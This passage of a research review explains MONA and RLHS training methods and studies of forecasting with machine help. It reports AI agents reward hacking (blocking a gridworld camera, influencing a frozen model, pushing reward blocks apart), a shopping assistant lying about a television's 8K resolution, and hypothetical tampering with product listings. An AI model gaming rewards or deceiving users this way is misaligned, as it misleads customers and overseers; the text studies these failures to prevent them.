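Further tests support the idea that the short horizon makes the agent safe, while approval makes it competent. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to achieve anything, yet it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. When the team started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to stop. This suggests that MONA removes the reward for hacking, rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering how to hack.

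In a larger version with four boxes, the agent sometimes needed two or three of them to block the camera, and the team could then lengthen the horizon further without causing hacks. Developers working on a real task wouldn't know how many steps the simplest hack takes, so they would have to guess, and a low guess would be safer.

### Six ways to form approval

Approval in the gridworld came from an expert who already knew how to play correctly. A real overseer needs another way to rate an action before its effects are known. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

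| How the overseer forms approval | Effect on performance | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Most restrictive, since the agent learns only steps that fit the overseer's own plan | Among the safest |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | The agent can learn plans that the overseer recognises as good but couldn't produce | Still quite safe, because the overseer has to see why the action helps |
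| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The agent can learn plans that only the predictor understands | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting score | The agent gets credit for benefits that the overseer didn't foresee | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
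| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning | Prevents only hacks that exploit something missing from the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning | No protection |

In general, the agent's measured reward rises and its safety falls as approval depends more on what the agent would actually achieve. The authors expect that overseers will often do best by predicting how useful an action is if the agent carries on. This standard is less strict than asking how the overseers would finish the job themselves, because people can recognise many good plans that they couldn't carry out. The main experiments with language models used this kind of approval.

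Asking a stronger predictor comes closest to human-judged prediction, but it can lead the overseer to approve a hack without recognising it. Suppose the council can't judge river gauges, so it asks a prediction market which sites would lead to the best flood record. Some traders work out that gauges on the hill would never get wet, and they bid up the price of that site. The forecast is accurate, but the price doesn't show why, so the council approves the site. The authors call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of relying on someone who knows more than you do and may not share your aims. With a stronger predictor, MONA limits the agent to plans the predictor understands, which is less reassuring than limiting it to plans the overseer understands.

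Filan worked out that this goes wrong when the overseer foresees a high score but not the bad way the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score has no reason to reward the steps that set up a hack, and one who foresees both the score and the method can refuse. In Filan's example, an agent proposes a new company, and the overseer correctly predicts that the company will make a lot of money but not that it will do so by something shady.

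Lindner thought people rarely end up in this position when they imagine the future themselves, though he agreed that a prediction market could put them there. Any machine forecast that gives results without reasons could do the same. A forecast that the gauges will record no floods would mislead the council, but adding the reason, that the river can't reach them, would reveal the trick. Better predictions let an overseer approve more good plans, as with Move 37, but they are safe for training only if they also explain how the result comes about.

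An overseer who finishes the task themselves can be misled in a similar way. If the agent's gauges are already on the hill when the council takes over in a simulator, the council may build a modest wall, see a perfect record and rate the gauges highly, unintentionally completing the agent's hack.

Farquhar and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, finish each episode, and they used the final result as the approval. The agent could no longer gain from its own later actions, but it quickly learned to gain by influencing the frozen copy, and the reward hacking returned. The researchers therefore prefer foresight to the hindsight ratings of RLHS, another training method from 2025, which shows people a simulated outcome before they rate an action.

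The 2025 paper Shah co-wrote marks a shift from his 2020 reply to Ngo, because it places rating a whole sequence of actions after it has been carried out at the unsafe end of the range. An experiment now gives some support to Ngo's worry about manipulation, although the judge was a model and the task had only two steps.

### Approval learned from examples

The gridworld experiments used a perfect expert as the overseer, which developers could not build in practice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to make a more practical overseer by learning approval from examples. For each move, one simple model estimated the probability that it led to intended play, and another estimated the probability that it led to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so a move with estimates of 0.5 and 0.2 would receive 0.3.

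| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm what the data show but do not repeat the experiment. Only the last row is new. With learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it also rarely did what the designers wanted.

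It is unclear how much MONA contributed to the absence of hacking. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings once. With longer training, the agent might become competent, or it might start to block the camera.

The method also needs examples of hacks to learn from. These are easy to label in a gridworld, because everybody knows the trick. But MONA's main attraction is that it should work against hacks the overseer can't recognise, and nobody could label those. A fairer test would train the approval model only on people's opinions of which moves look useful.

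Heath's results show that the quality of the approval matters a great deal in practice. It had looked like a secondary problem in the original experiments, where agents coped well with random noise as long as the team could adjust the horizon. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that he most wanted to see a realistic demonstration next, with agents that developers were actually trying to make good at a task, which another gridworld experiment doesn't provide.

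### What the agent gives up

A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent, because it isn't trying to maximise the total. If the measure is faulty, as in the coding experiment, this may be no loss. The real drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that surprise its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

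Two of the paper's theoretical results show how strict the limit is. If the approval accurately reflects how well a perfect player would do after each action, a MONA agent plays perfectly. If it accurately reflects how well some human expert would do, the agent does at least as well as that expert. It can do better because at every turn it picks the action that would leave the expert best placed, which the expert might miss. An agent that only imitates the expert can't improve this way.

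The second result's guarantee doesn't cover Move 37. Suppose the expert would win 50% of games after an ordinary move but only 40% after Move 37, because they wouldn't know how to follow it up. AlphaGo, which can, would win 60% after Move 37. An agent that chooses moves by the expert's chances of winning would play the ordinary move. Its own chance of winning would then be ten percentage points lower than if it had played Move 37, even though the expert's estimates are all correct.

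Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 was the best example. When Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, returned to the board and saw the move, he thought hard about it rather than dismissing it as a blunder, and the commentators found it unusual but not absurd. A top professional might have given it a fairly good rating, though a strong amateur probably wouldn't. Filan thought some of the new opening moves AI has introduced were better examples, because people see their point only after playing the game forward about ten moves.

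That suggests an overseer could reduce the loss in performance by looking only a short way ahead. A Go game lasts about 200 moves, and an overseer who could look ten moves ahead, a twentieth of the game, might still recognise many of the surprising moves. Filan proposed testing this by training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. He expected MONA to miss some exceptional moves but still play well above human level, since people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing them. He said the same of research, where he often recognises a student's proposal as excellent although he would never have thought of it.

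In Go, only winning counts, so there would be no reason to accept even a small loss of playing strength. Accepting some loss can make sense when the reward may be wrong. A flood plan that scores well for reasons nobody understands might be brilliant, or it might score well only because its gauges are on a hill, where floodwater doesn't reach them, and the council can't tell which. MONA gives up both kinds of plan. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often each kind occurs and how much harm the bad ones would do.

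### When the cost is worth paying

The MONA paper, published in early 2025, said that the AI systems of the time probably didn't need MONA and advised developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it when they found it. Thaman's 2026 benchmark partly supports this advice, because simple changes to the environment removed most of the cheating there, but a benchmark can only count the hacks its designer knows how to detect.

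The authors recommended using MONA sooner where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitoring to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that the monitor catches disappear while the ones it misses survive and spread.

Switching to MONA would change little for chatbots. Lindner pointed out that the usual form of RLHF already resembles it, because people rate one answer at a time and developers train the model to do well on that answer alone. Chatbots trained this way tend to flatter users, and neither method removes the incentive to do so, because a model can flatter within a single answer.

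The difference is larger for agents that work on long tasks. Ordinary training might let an agent work on a research problem for a day and then score the result. With MONA, the agent might work for an hour before somebody judged whether its approach was promising. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. A step that is too long can contain an entire hack, which MONA can't prevent because it has no effect inside a step.

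Shorter steps need more ratings. If an agent trains on 10,000 eight-hour tasks, scoring the results takes 10,000 ratings, while scoring every hour of work takes 80,000. MONA saves some computation, and Lindner's team found that rewarding good first steps also helped agents explore more efficiently. Lindner still suspected that collecting the approval would take more resources than the method saved. Developers could train a model to supply most of the ratings, as they do in RLHF, but the agent would then learn only as much foresight as that model had learned from people.

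## Do simulated outcomes make human feedback better?

An overseer who rates actions before their effects are known has to predict those effects. People are often bad at this, and an AI system that talks to them can make them worse at it. A customer who has just spoken to a confident shopping assistant may rate the conversation highly and discover a problem with the product only when it arrives. MONA can't prevent this kind of deception because it happens entirely within a single answer.

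In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed having evaluators rate an assistant only after seeing a simulated outcome of its answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a model to simulate what the user would do after hearing the answer and what would happen as a result. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and some users would suffer the bad ones.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

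Liang and colleagues judge an assistant by the user's total utility after the conversation, with later steps discounted as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Someone who rates an answer immediately has to estimate that total from what they believe at the time, which gives the foresight value:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × EU(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "television B has 8K resolution", and b(s) is the probability the person gives it after the conversation. The person's state of mind, z, determines what they do next, and EU(s, z) is the utility they can then expect. The hindsight value uses a simulator's probabilities, w(s), in place of the person's:

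hindsight value = Σ w(s) × EU(s, z)

The assistant's words affect both values through z, as they should, since advice is supposed to change what people do. But they also affect b(s), so an assistant can raise the foresight value just by raising the person's hopes.

Suppose a customer is about to buy television B, which doesn't have 8K resolution. An 8K television is worth 1 to the customer and any other television is worth −1. If an honest assistant leaves the customer thinking there is a 40% chance of 8K, the foresight value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the assistant lies and the customer becomes 95% sure of 8K, the value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the lie raises the rating by 1.1 even though the television is the same.

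Now suppose a poor simulator gives B a 30% chance of having 8K. The hindsight value of buying B is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 whatever the assistant claims, so the lie no longer makes the purchase look better. The central argument for RLHS is that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no reason to distort the prediction, provided the assistant's words can't influence the simulator. If the simulator is a language model, developers can prevent that influence by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

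The simulator's mistakes can still do harm because the assistant influences which purchase is simulated. Suppose the simulator gives B an 80% chance of having 8K and television C a 60% chance, when in fact only C has it. Buying B then has a hindsight value of 0.6 and buying C only 0.2, so the assistant would learn to steer customers towards B, and lying might be the easiest way. The simulator can be wrong about the exact probabilities, but it must rank the user's options roughly correctly.

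It also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a simulation can miss by stopping after N steps. If the reward at each step varies within a range R, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With R = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only what happens after the simulation stops, not errors in the simulated steps.

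### Shopping for an 8K television

The main experiments took place in a simulated shop. A customer choosing among three televisions wants one with 8K resolution, preferably the cheapest. The assistant can see the full product details, but the customer has to ask for them.

| Television | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

An assistant trained on immediate ratings correctly told the customer that A and C had 8K, but then claimed that B did too and recommended it as the most affordable choice. The customer, played by a language model, bought B. Anyone rating the assistant at that moment would be pleased, thinking they had saved $428 compared with C. An assistant trained with simulated hindsight recommended C, and the customer bought it.

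The researchers scored purchases by what they called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a product that meets the requirement scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. So C scores 1, and A scores 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77. If an unspecified resolution counts as a failure, B scores −1.

In another version of the example, none of the televisions had 8K. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told the customer that none did. A customer who believes the second assistant can leave with a score of 0.

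Training with hindsight didn't always produce honest advice. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The assistant said that only A met the requirement, so the customer bought A. The purchase scored 770 / 950, or about 0.81, and a customer who learns only that A's racks adjust would have no reason to complain.

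Liang and colleagues call this a shortcoming of "partial hindsight", in which the evaluator learns only some of what happened and may never hear about the products the customer didn't buy. They also tested "oracle hindsight", which gives the evaluator all the information. A council that saw simulated results only for the flood defence it chose would likewise not learn whether another plan would have been better.

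### Training with a model as judge

Besides the shop, the researchers built two similar settings, one for restaurant recommendations and one for advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each option had a price and eight other features. For each one, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation. In each comparison, a judge read two conversations with different assistants and chose the better service.

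A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the outcomes and acted as the judge. No person supplied any of the training ratings, either for RLHS or for the version with immediate feedback, which the paper calls RLHF. The comparison between the two is still fair because both used the same judge.

In the shop, the results for one of the smaller assistants, Llama-2-7B, were as follows. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

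| When the judge rated the assistant | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, its ratings rose while true utility fell. It learned to exaggerate good features and leave out bad ones, which the researchers call "positive illusion". By the end of training, its ratings were almost perfect, but its customers would have been much better off buying nothing.

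The last row supports the argument about inaccurate simulators. The assistant's own model was much smaller than Llama-3.1-70B and simulated outcomes less accurately, yet most of the improvement remained. The difference between 0.18 and 0.12 is small enough to be due to chance. But whether a product meets a stated requirement is easy to simulate, so the result shows little about advice whose effects take years to appear.

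Liang and colleagues trained the assistants only on shopping, but also tested them on general benchmarks. On one test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, a Llama-3-8B model scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after RLHS. RLHS seems to have made the model only slightly less flattering outside shopping, as a measure of how far its answers shift to suit the user's preferences fell from 0.685 to 0.667. Immediate feedback raised it to 0.700.

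### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try the trained assistants in ten shopping scenarios. For each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature they needed and the price, and they read answers the assistants had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

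| Measure | Immediate feedback | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People's immediate ratings of the two assistants were almost the same, and diverged widely only after people learned what they had bought. A shop that surveyed customers only at the end of each chat would have seen no reason to prefer the honest RLHS assistant, even though the other one left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings of the RLHS assistant also correlated with true utility, whereas the researchers found no significant relationship for the other assistant.

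This is good evidence that simulated hindsight can train a more useful shopping assistant. It is weaker evidence about human feedback, because people tested the finished assistants but did not train them, and the outcomes they saw were real product details, not simulated ones. The task was also an easy case for hindsight, with a single clear requirement that anyone could check. Participants typically spent about five minutes on it and had none of their own money at stake.

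To test whether the model could fairly replace human judges, the researchers had 30 people compare the assistants in each of ten other scenarios. The model agreed with the majority every time, and its choices about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. But with only ten scenarios, a judge that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. Majority votes also hide disagreement between individuals, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that users may value the same outcome differently.

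### People rating imagined behaviour

Researchers had people rate imagined behaviour before RLHS. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method for teaching an agent which situations are good or unsafe without putting it in danger. A model first learns from recorded data how the world responds to actions. A program then uses this model to create clips of imagined behaviour, and a user labels what happens in them as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels, and the agent uses it to plan.

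RLHS simulates what would follow from an answer the assistant actually gave. ReQueST instead searches for whichever clips would teach the reward model most, even if no agent has ever behaved that way. It looks for four kinds:

- clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- clips that the reward model scores very highly, in case it is wrong about them
- clips that it scores very badly, to collect examples of danger
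- clips unlike any that the user has already labelled

For each kind, the program picks the clip τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how well the clip fits the description, p(τ) is the clip's likelihood under the learned world model, and λ sets the weight on realism. In a car-racing game, clips were incomprehensible when this weight was too low. But in a simple navigation task, unrealistic clips were essential because they showed places the agent would never have reached in training.

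That task had a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started far from the trap and rarely came near it, but in the test it started on the trap's side of the map. Agents that had learned only from real behaviour in training failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. The search also exposed a mistake in the reward model before the agent could exploit it. Early on, the model gave its highest scores to an area beyond the goal because the examples had improved in that direction. Labelling that area neutral fixed this.

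The "users" in these experiments were programs that knew the right answers. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the approach with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional world. A model learned from their exploration to generate new clips, and contractors spent another 10 hours rating such clips. The agent's task was to collect three apples without falling off an edge. This training led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed over 900 falls to learn the task even in its best case. But the ReQueST agent collected only two apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

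The contractors rated each moment by how close the agent was to an apple, so under their ratings alone, the best strategy would have been to stand beside an apple forever. Rahtz and colleagues prevented this by adding an automatic bonus for eating the apple.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tried to make imagined behaviour easier to use by dropping ReQueST's slow search. Instead, a person plays a driving game inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, then compares pairs of clips from the session and gives a reason for each choice. Preferences based on safety can count for more than other preferences, for instance 1 instead of 0.75. In tests with real users, this method took much less computation, and giving reasons could make the agent drive more safely, though the agent sometimes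 performed worse as a result.

*RLHS* doesn't settle whether judgements of imagined behaviour are as useful as judgements of real behaviour. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) reports that learning from imagined behaviour didn't require substantially more comparisons than learning from real behaviour. But the researchers had a language model choose the relevant features first, and the method did much worse when they generated examples directly from the agent's raw observations.

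A simulator's errors can also mislead the rater. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two simulated routes through a maze. One reaches the goal in seven steps, and the other in three by passing through a wall. A rater asked to pick the better route may choose the shorter one and so reward the simulator's mistake. The television simulator that overrated B would cause the same problem.

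Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest asking people which of two clips looks more realistic and using the answers to correct the simulator. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the simulator's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. The answers came from a program that had the correct physics built in, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. People can easily spot something walking through a wall, but a council probably couldn't tell whether a simulated river was rising realistically.

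### Why MONA's authors disagree

Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS addresses flattery, but they regard flattery as a single-step problem and worry that hindsight ratings make reward hacking over several steps more likely. For future systems much more capable than people, they would rather use foresight feedback and deal with misleading single answers in other ways, such as tools that help people evaluate work they couldn't judge unaided.

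Much of the disagreement arises from differences in what the assistant can change. In the simulated shop, the assistant can only talk, and nothing it says changes a television's resolution, so developers can leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt without losing any facts about the product. If an agent acts on the world, developers can't simply leave out its actions, because those actions help determine the outcome.

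Suppose the shop also lets its assistant edit the product listings, and the simulator takes its facts from them. The assistant changes B's listing to say 8K and later recommends B to a customer. The simulator uses the listing and predicts a satisfied buyer, so an evaluator who judges by the simulated outcome gives a high rating. If training also uses that rating to reward the edit, the assistant learns to falsify listings. Under MONA, later sales couldn't increase the reward for the edit.

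A simulator that used the manufacturer's specifications would solve this problem. It would show the buyer unpacking a television without 8K, and the evaluator would mark the assistant down. So hindsight ratings don't always reward tampering, but whoever builds the simulation has to protect every source of information the agent could alter. The evaluator must also recognise what is wrong with the outcome. In the loan experiment, where a frozen model finished the task, the outcome looked good because the score left out the rule against using nationality.

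Rahtz and colleagues tested for tampering in a second version of their apple world, where the distance between two red blocks determined the agent's reward. An ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward high and collected hardly any apples. The agent that had learned from people's ratings of imagined clips was the only one that could do the task, because the contractors had given low ratings to clips in which it came near a block. But the researchers had told them to do so. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems might tamper in ways people can't recognise. Varma, who worked on this experiment, later co-wrote the MONA paper, which is about that possibility.

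Hindsight therefore suits an assistant that gives advice and leaves the decision to the user, especially if the results come soon and are easy for anyone to judge. Shopping advice meets all these conditions, and much other everyday advice nearly does. Foresight suits agents that carry out long tasks and can affect the evidence people later use to judge them, as long as someone can tell whether each step makes sense.

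Some cases, such as financial advice, suit neither method. It may take thirty years to learn whether an adviser's recommendation was good, and the client can't judge it properly beforehand. A simulation could help if it were accurate over that period, but Liang and colleagues say that complicated processes with many stages will need a more adaptable form of hindsight than the one they tested.

A developer could combine the two methods by simulating what a customer would do with a single answer and using foresight to rate any step that alters listings or records. The rating of an answer would still depend on its simulated outcome, so the developer would have to ensure that nothing the agent had done earlier could affect the simulation.

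No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested such a combination, or to have trained the same agent by both methods. Liang and colleagues still compared RLHS with RLHF in the final version of their paper, published in July 2026. Heath compared several sources of approval for MONA, including deliberately inaccurate ones, but none in which a person rated a simulated outcome. The shop would suit a direct comparison. Researchers could let the assistant edit listings, train it by each method, and count the false listings and the customers who regret their purchases.

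## Do people forecast better with machine forecasts?

Outside training, people consult machine predictions as advice, which helps only if they use it well. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of such advice from a language model in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they gave online participants six questions whose answers would be known by the new year, and analysed the forecasts of 991 people. Each answer was a number, such as how many commercial flights would be operating worldwide on 31 December or how many roubles a dollar would buy.

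Before language models, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested whether people forecast geopolitical events better when they can see statistical models' predictions (described in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, 2026). One system from the competition beat people working alone, but its users couldn't discuss a question with the model.

### A good assistant and an overconfident one

Schoenegger and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three chatbots. Participants had to use their chatbot at least once, but could otherwise rely on it as much as they liked.

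Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, without internet access. The researchers told one to work like a superforecaster, starting from the base rate (how often similar things had happened) and then adjusting for the case at hand. They told the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

The researchers divided each error by the control group's standard deviation on that question so that they could average across questions about things as different as flights and roubles. Lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

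| Assistant | Average error | Without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo as superforecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both GPT-4-Turbo assistants helped, cutting the average error by 24% and 28%. The difference between them was small enough to be chance.

The last column leaves out a question about the computing speed of the bitcoin network, a very large number in the units used. Many participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer in the group with the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and so closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant did better than the overconfident one, but the researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data.

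The overconfident assistant was a bad forecaster, so people can't have gained only by copying accurate answers. When the researchers put the questions to it directly, it overestimated sea arrivals in Europe by 471% and flights by 46%. The superforecasting assistant overestimated sea arrivals by 20% and underestimated flights by 4%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through numbers and uncertainty with a capable model helped people by making them think harder.

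The experiment can't confirm this. The control group's model was weaker and refused to forecast, so either difference could explain the result. Every group also used a chatbot, so the experiment can't rule out that the control chatbot made people's forecasts worse, although Schoenegger and colleagues think this unlikely.

A more mundane explanation is that both assistants gave people a rough idea of the number's size. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, so even an estimate that is 46% too high greatly helps someone who might otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. On that question the overconfident assistant cut the average error from 0.39 to 0.03. On the exchange rate, which anyone can look up, its users did slightly worse than the control group, with an error of 0.78 against 0.67. If this explanation is right, the gain should be smaller on questions where people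 already know the plausible range, including most yes-or-no questions.

### Three styles of use in Berkeley

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) reports a pilot study in Berkeley, California, with 78 participants in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and each of the other fourteen could use one of four language models. Every team discussed ten yes-or-no questions drawn from a pool of 30 on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events. Each member then gave their own probability.

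Ming afterwards sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer and added little. "Validators" already had a guess and used the model to check it. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with the model. They typically explored what might make the forecast wrong, while the model supplied data and base rates. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

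| Group | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |

The Cyborgs' forecasts scored close to the market's 3.5 and slightly better than those of the best model alone. The Validators scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

Nobody was assigned a style, so the Cyborgs' better forecasts may not be due to how they used AI. If curious people forecast well and also enjoy arguing with chatbots, they would do well as Cyborgs even if the arguing were useless. The Cyborgs did score higher than other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility, taking other people's perspectives and reasoning tests. Ming therefore treats the comparisons between styles as descriptive, and plans a larger study that will try to assign styles where possible.

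Personality can hardly be the whole explanation, though. The 35 people without AI all scored close to 14.7, with a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so even the most curious of them came nowhere near 3.8. The Cyborgs must have had outside help. It may have come from their conversation with the model, but they could also have copied the market price, which was on a public website and would have scored about 3.5. Ming intends to control the timing of forecasts relative to the market in the next study. There are also fewer independent observations than the table suggests, since teammates discussed the same questions.

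The teams' assignment supports only a comparison between everyone who had AI and everyone who didn't. Weighting the three styles by their numbers gives the AI users an average of about 13.6, against 14.7 for the others. Access to a model barely helped on average because nine Validators cancelled most of the other 33 people's gains. An organisation that gives its staff a chatbot gets this average result unless it can change how they use it, though Ming argues that the average hides the interesting part.

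### Will the finding replicate?

Experts might use machine forecasts better than students and online volunteers do. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 researchers on a problem from their own work, predicting whether a published finding would hold up when somebody repeated the study.

The researchers traded in prediction markets. Each market sold contracts that paid out if a particular finding replicated, and a closing price of $0.70 meant a 70% chance that it would. In the "hybrid" markets, people traded alongside programs that had learned from 402 earlier replications. The programs, which were not language models, used 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published. They traded all day, while people came and went. The experiments ran in April 2023 and covered 30 findings in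 six fields. Only economics, sociology and psychology also had markets without programs.

| Field | People only | People and programs | Programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Average | 0.443 | 0.453 | 0.484 |

The figures are the average distance between the final price and the outcome. None of the three arrangements did much better than a market that stayed at $0.50, which would score 0.5.

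Chakravorti and colleagues reasonably conclude that hybrid markets of people and programs mostly matched or beat the programs alone. It is less clear whether the programs helped the people. With the programs, people forecast better in sociology, worse in psychology and equally well in economics, but each field had only five findings, so one surprising replication could change any of these results.

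The programs' forecasts also added little information. Their prices for the 30 findings all lay between $0.61 and $0.76, so they predicted that every one would replicate, and 17 did. Forecasts this similar can't help an expert identify which findings to doubt, but they can push the price back up when the expert has good reason to doubt one. In one psychology market, people trading alone priced a finding that later failed to replicate at $0.17. When the programs traded too, the price ended at $0.57.

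### Shops and bakeries

Companies were using machine forecasts long before chatbots existed, mostly to decide how much to stock. Field studies in these companies usually compare the machine's forecast with a version that staff have adjusted, so they show when people improve the machine's forecast, but not how well people would forecast without it.

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, worked with a large consumer-goods company that supplies an online retailer in China. They randomly divided 1,888 products into three groups. The machine predicted demand for the first group on its own. The company's 15 expert forecasters could step in at two of the six forecasting stages for the second group, and took part in all six for the third. The table gives the average error relative to actual demand.

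| Product and forecast period | Machine alone | Some human input | Full human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

Full human input halved the error for established products over the longer period and more than doubled it for new ones. Revilla and colleagues had predicted much of this pattern. The forecasters knew about promotions, marketing plans and supply problems that weren't in the machine's data, and for a familiar product they could tell how much these would matter. A new product has little sales history, and people tend to see trends in noise.

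These effects may be larger or smaller in normal times. The experiment ran for 50 weeks, but the analysis uses only the last of them, in April 2020, when the Covid pandemic had disrupted shopping and supply.

More accurate forecasts don't always improve business results. Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, analysed 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months at a bakery company that introduced an AI system. Staff soon came to rely on it, and forecast errors fell, but errors rose when staff overrode it. Waste also fell, but the forecasts drifted downwards and so did sales. The study analysed company records and was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have contributed to the fall in sales.

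Forecasts can become more accurate without increasing sales. Suppose a loaf costs $1 to bake and sells for $3, unsold loaves are worthless, and daily demand is equally likely to be 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120 loaves.

| Loaves baked | Average error | Loaves wasted | Loaves sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 6 | 94 | $182 |
| 110 | 14 | 12 | 98 | $184 |

Baking 100 loaves gives the smaller error and half the waste, but also lower sales and profit. The error measure treats one loaf too many and one too few as equally bad, but the bakery loses $1 on the first and $2 on the second. A baker who routinely adds ten loaves to the forecast therefore looks like a poor forecaster, even though adding them is the right decision for the shop. In expected-value terms, the baker keeps the forecast's probabilities (P) and applies the right utilities (U).

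Some bakers deliberately overrule the machine's forecasts. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, combined data on almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain with interviews. The bakers drew on what they saw and sensed on the spot, which the system didn't take into account, and they cared about more than efficiency. A study that counts only forecast errors would treat these decisions as human error.

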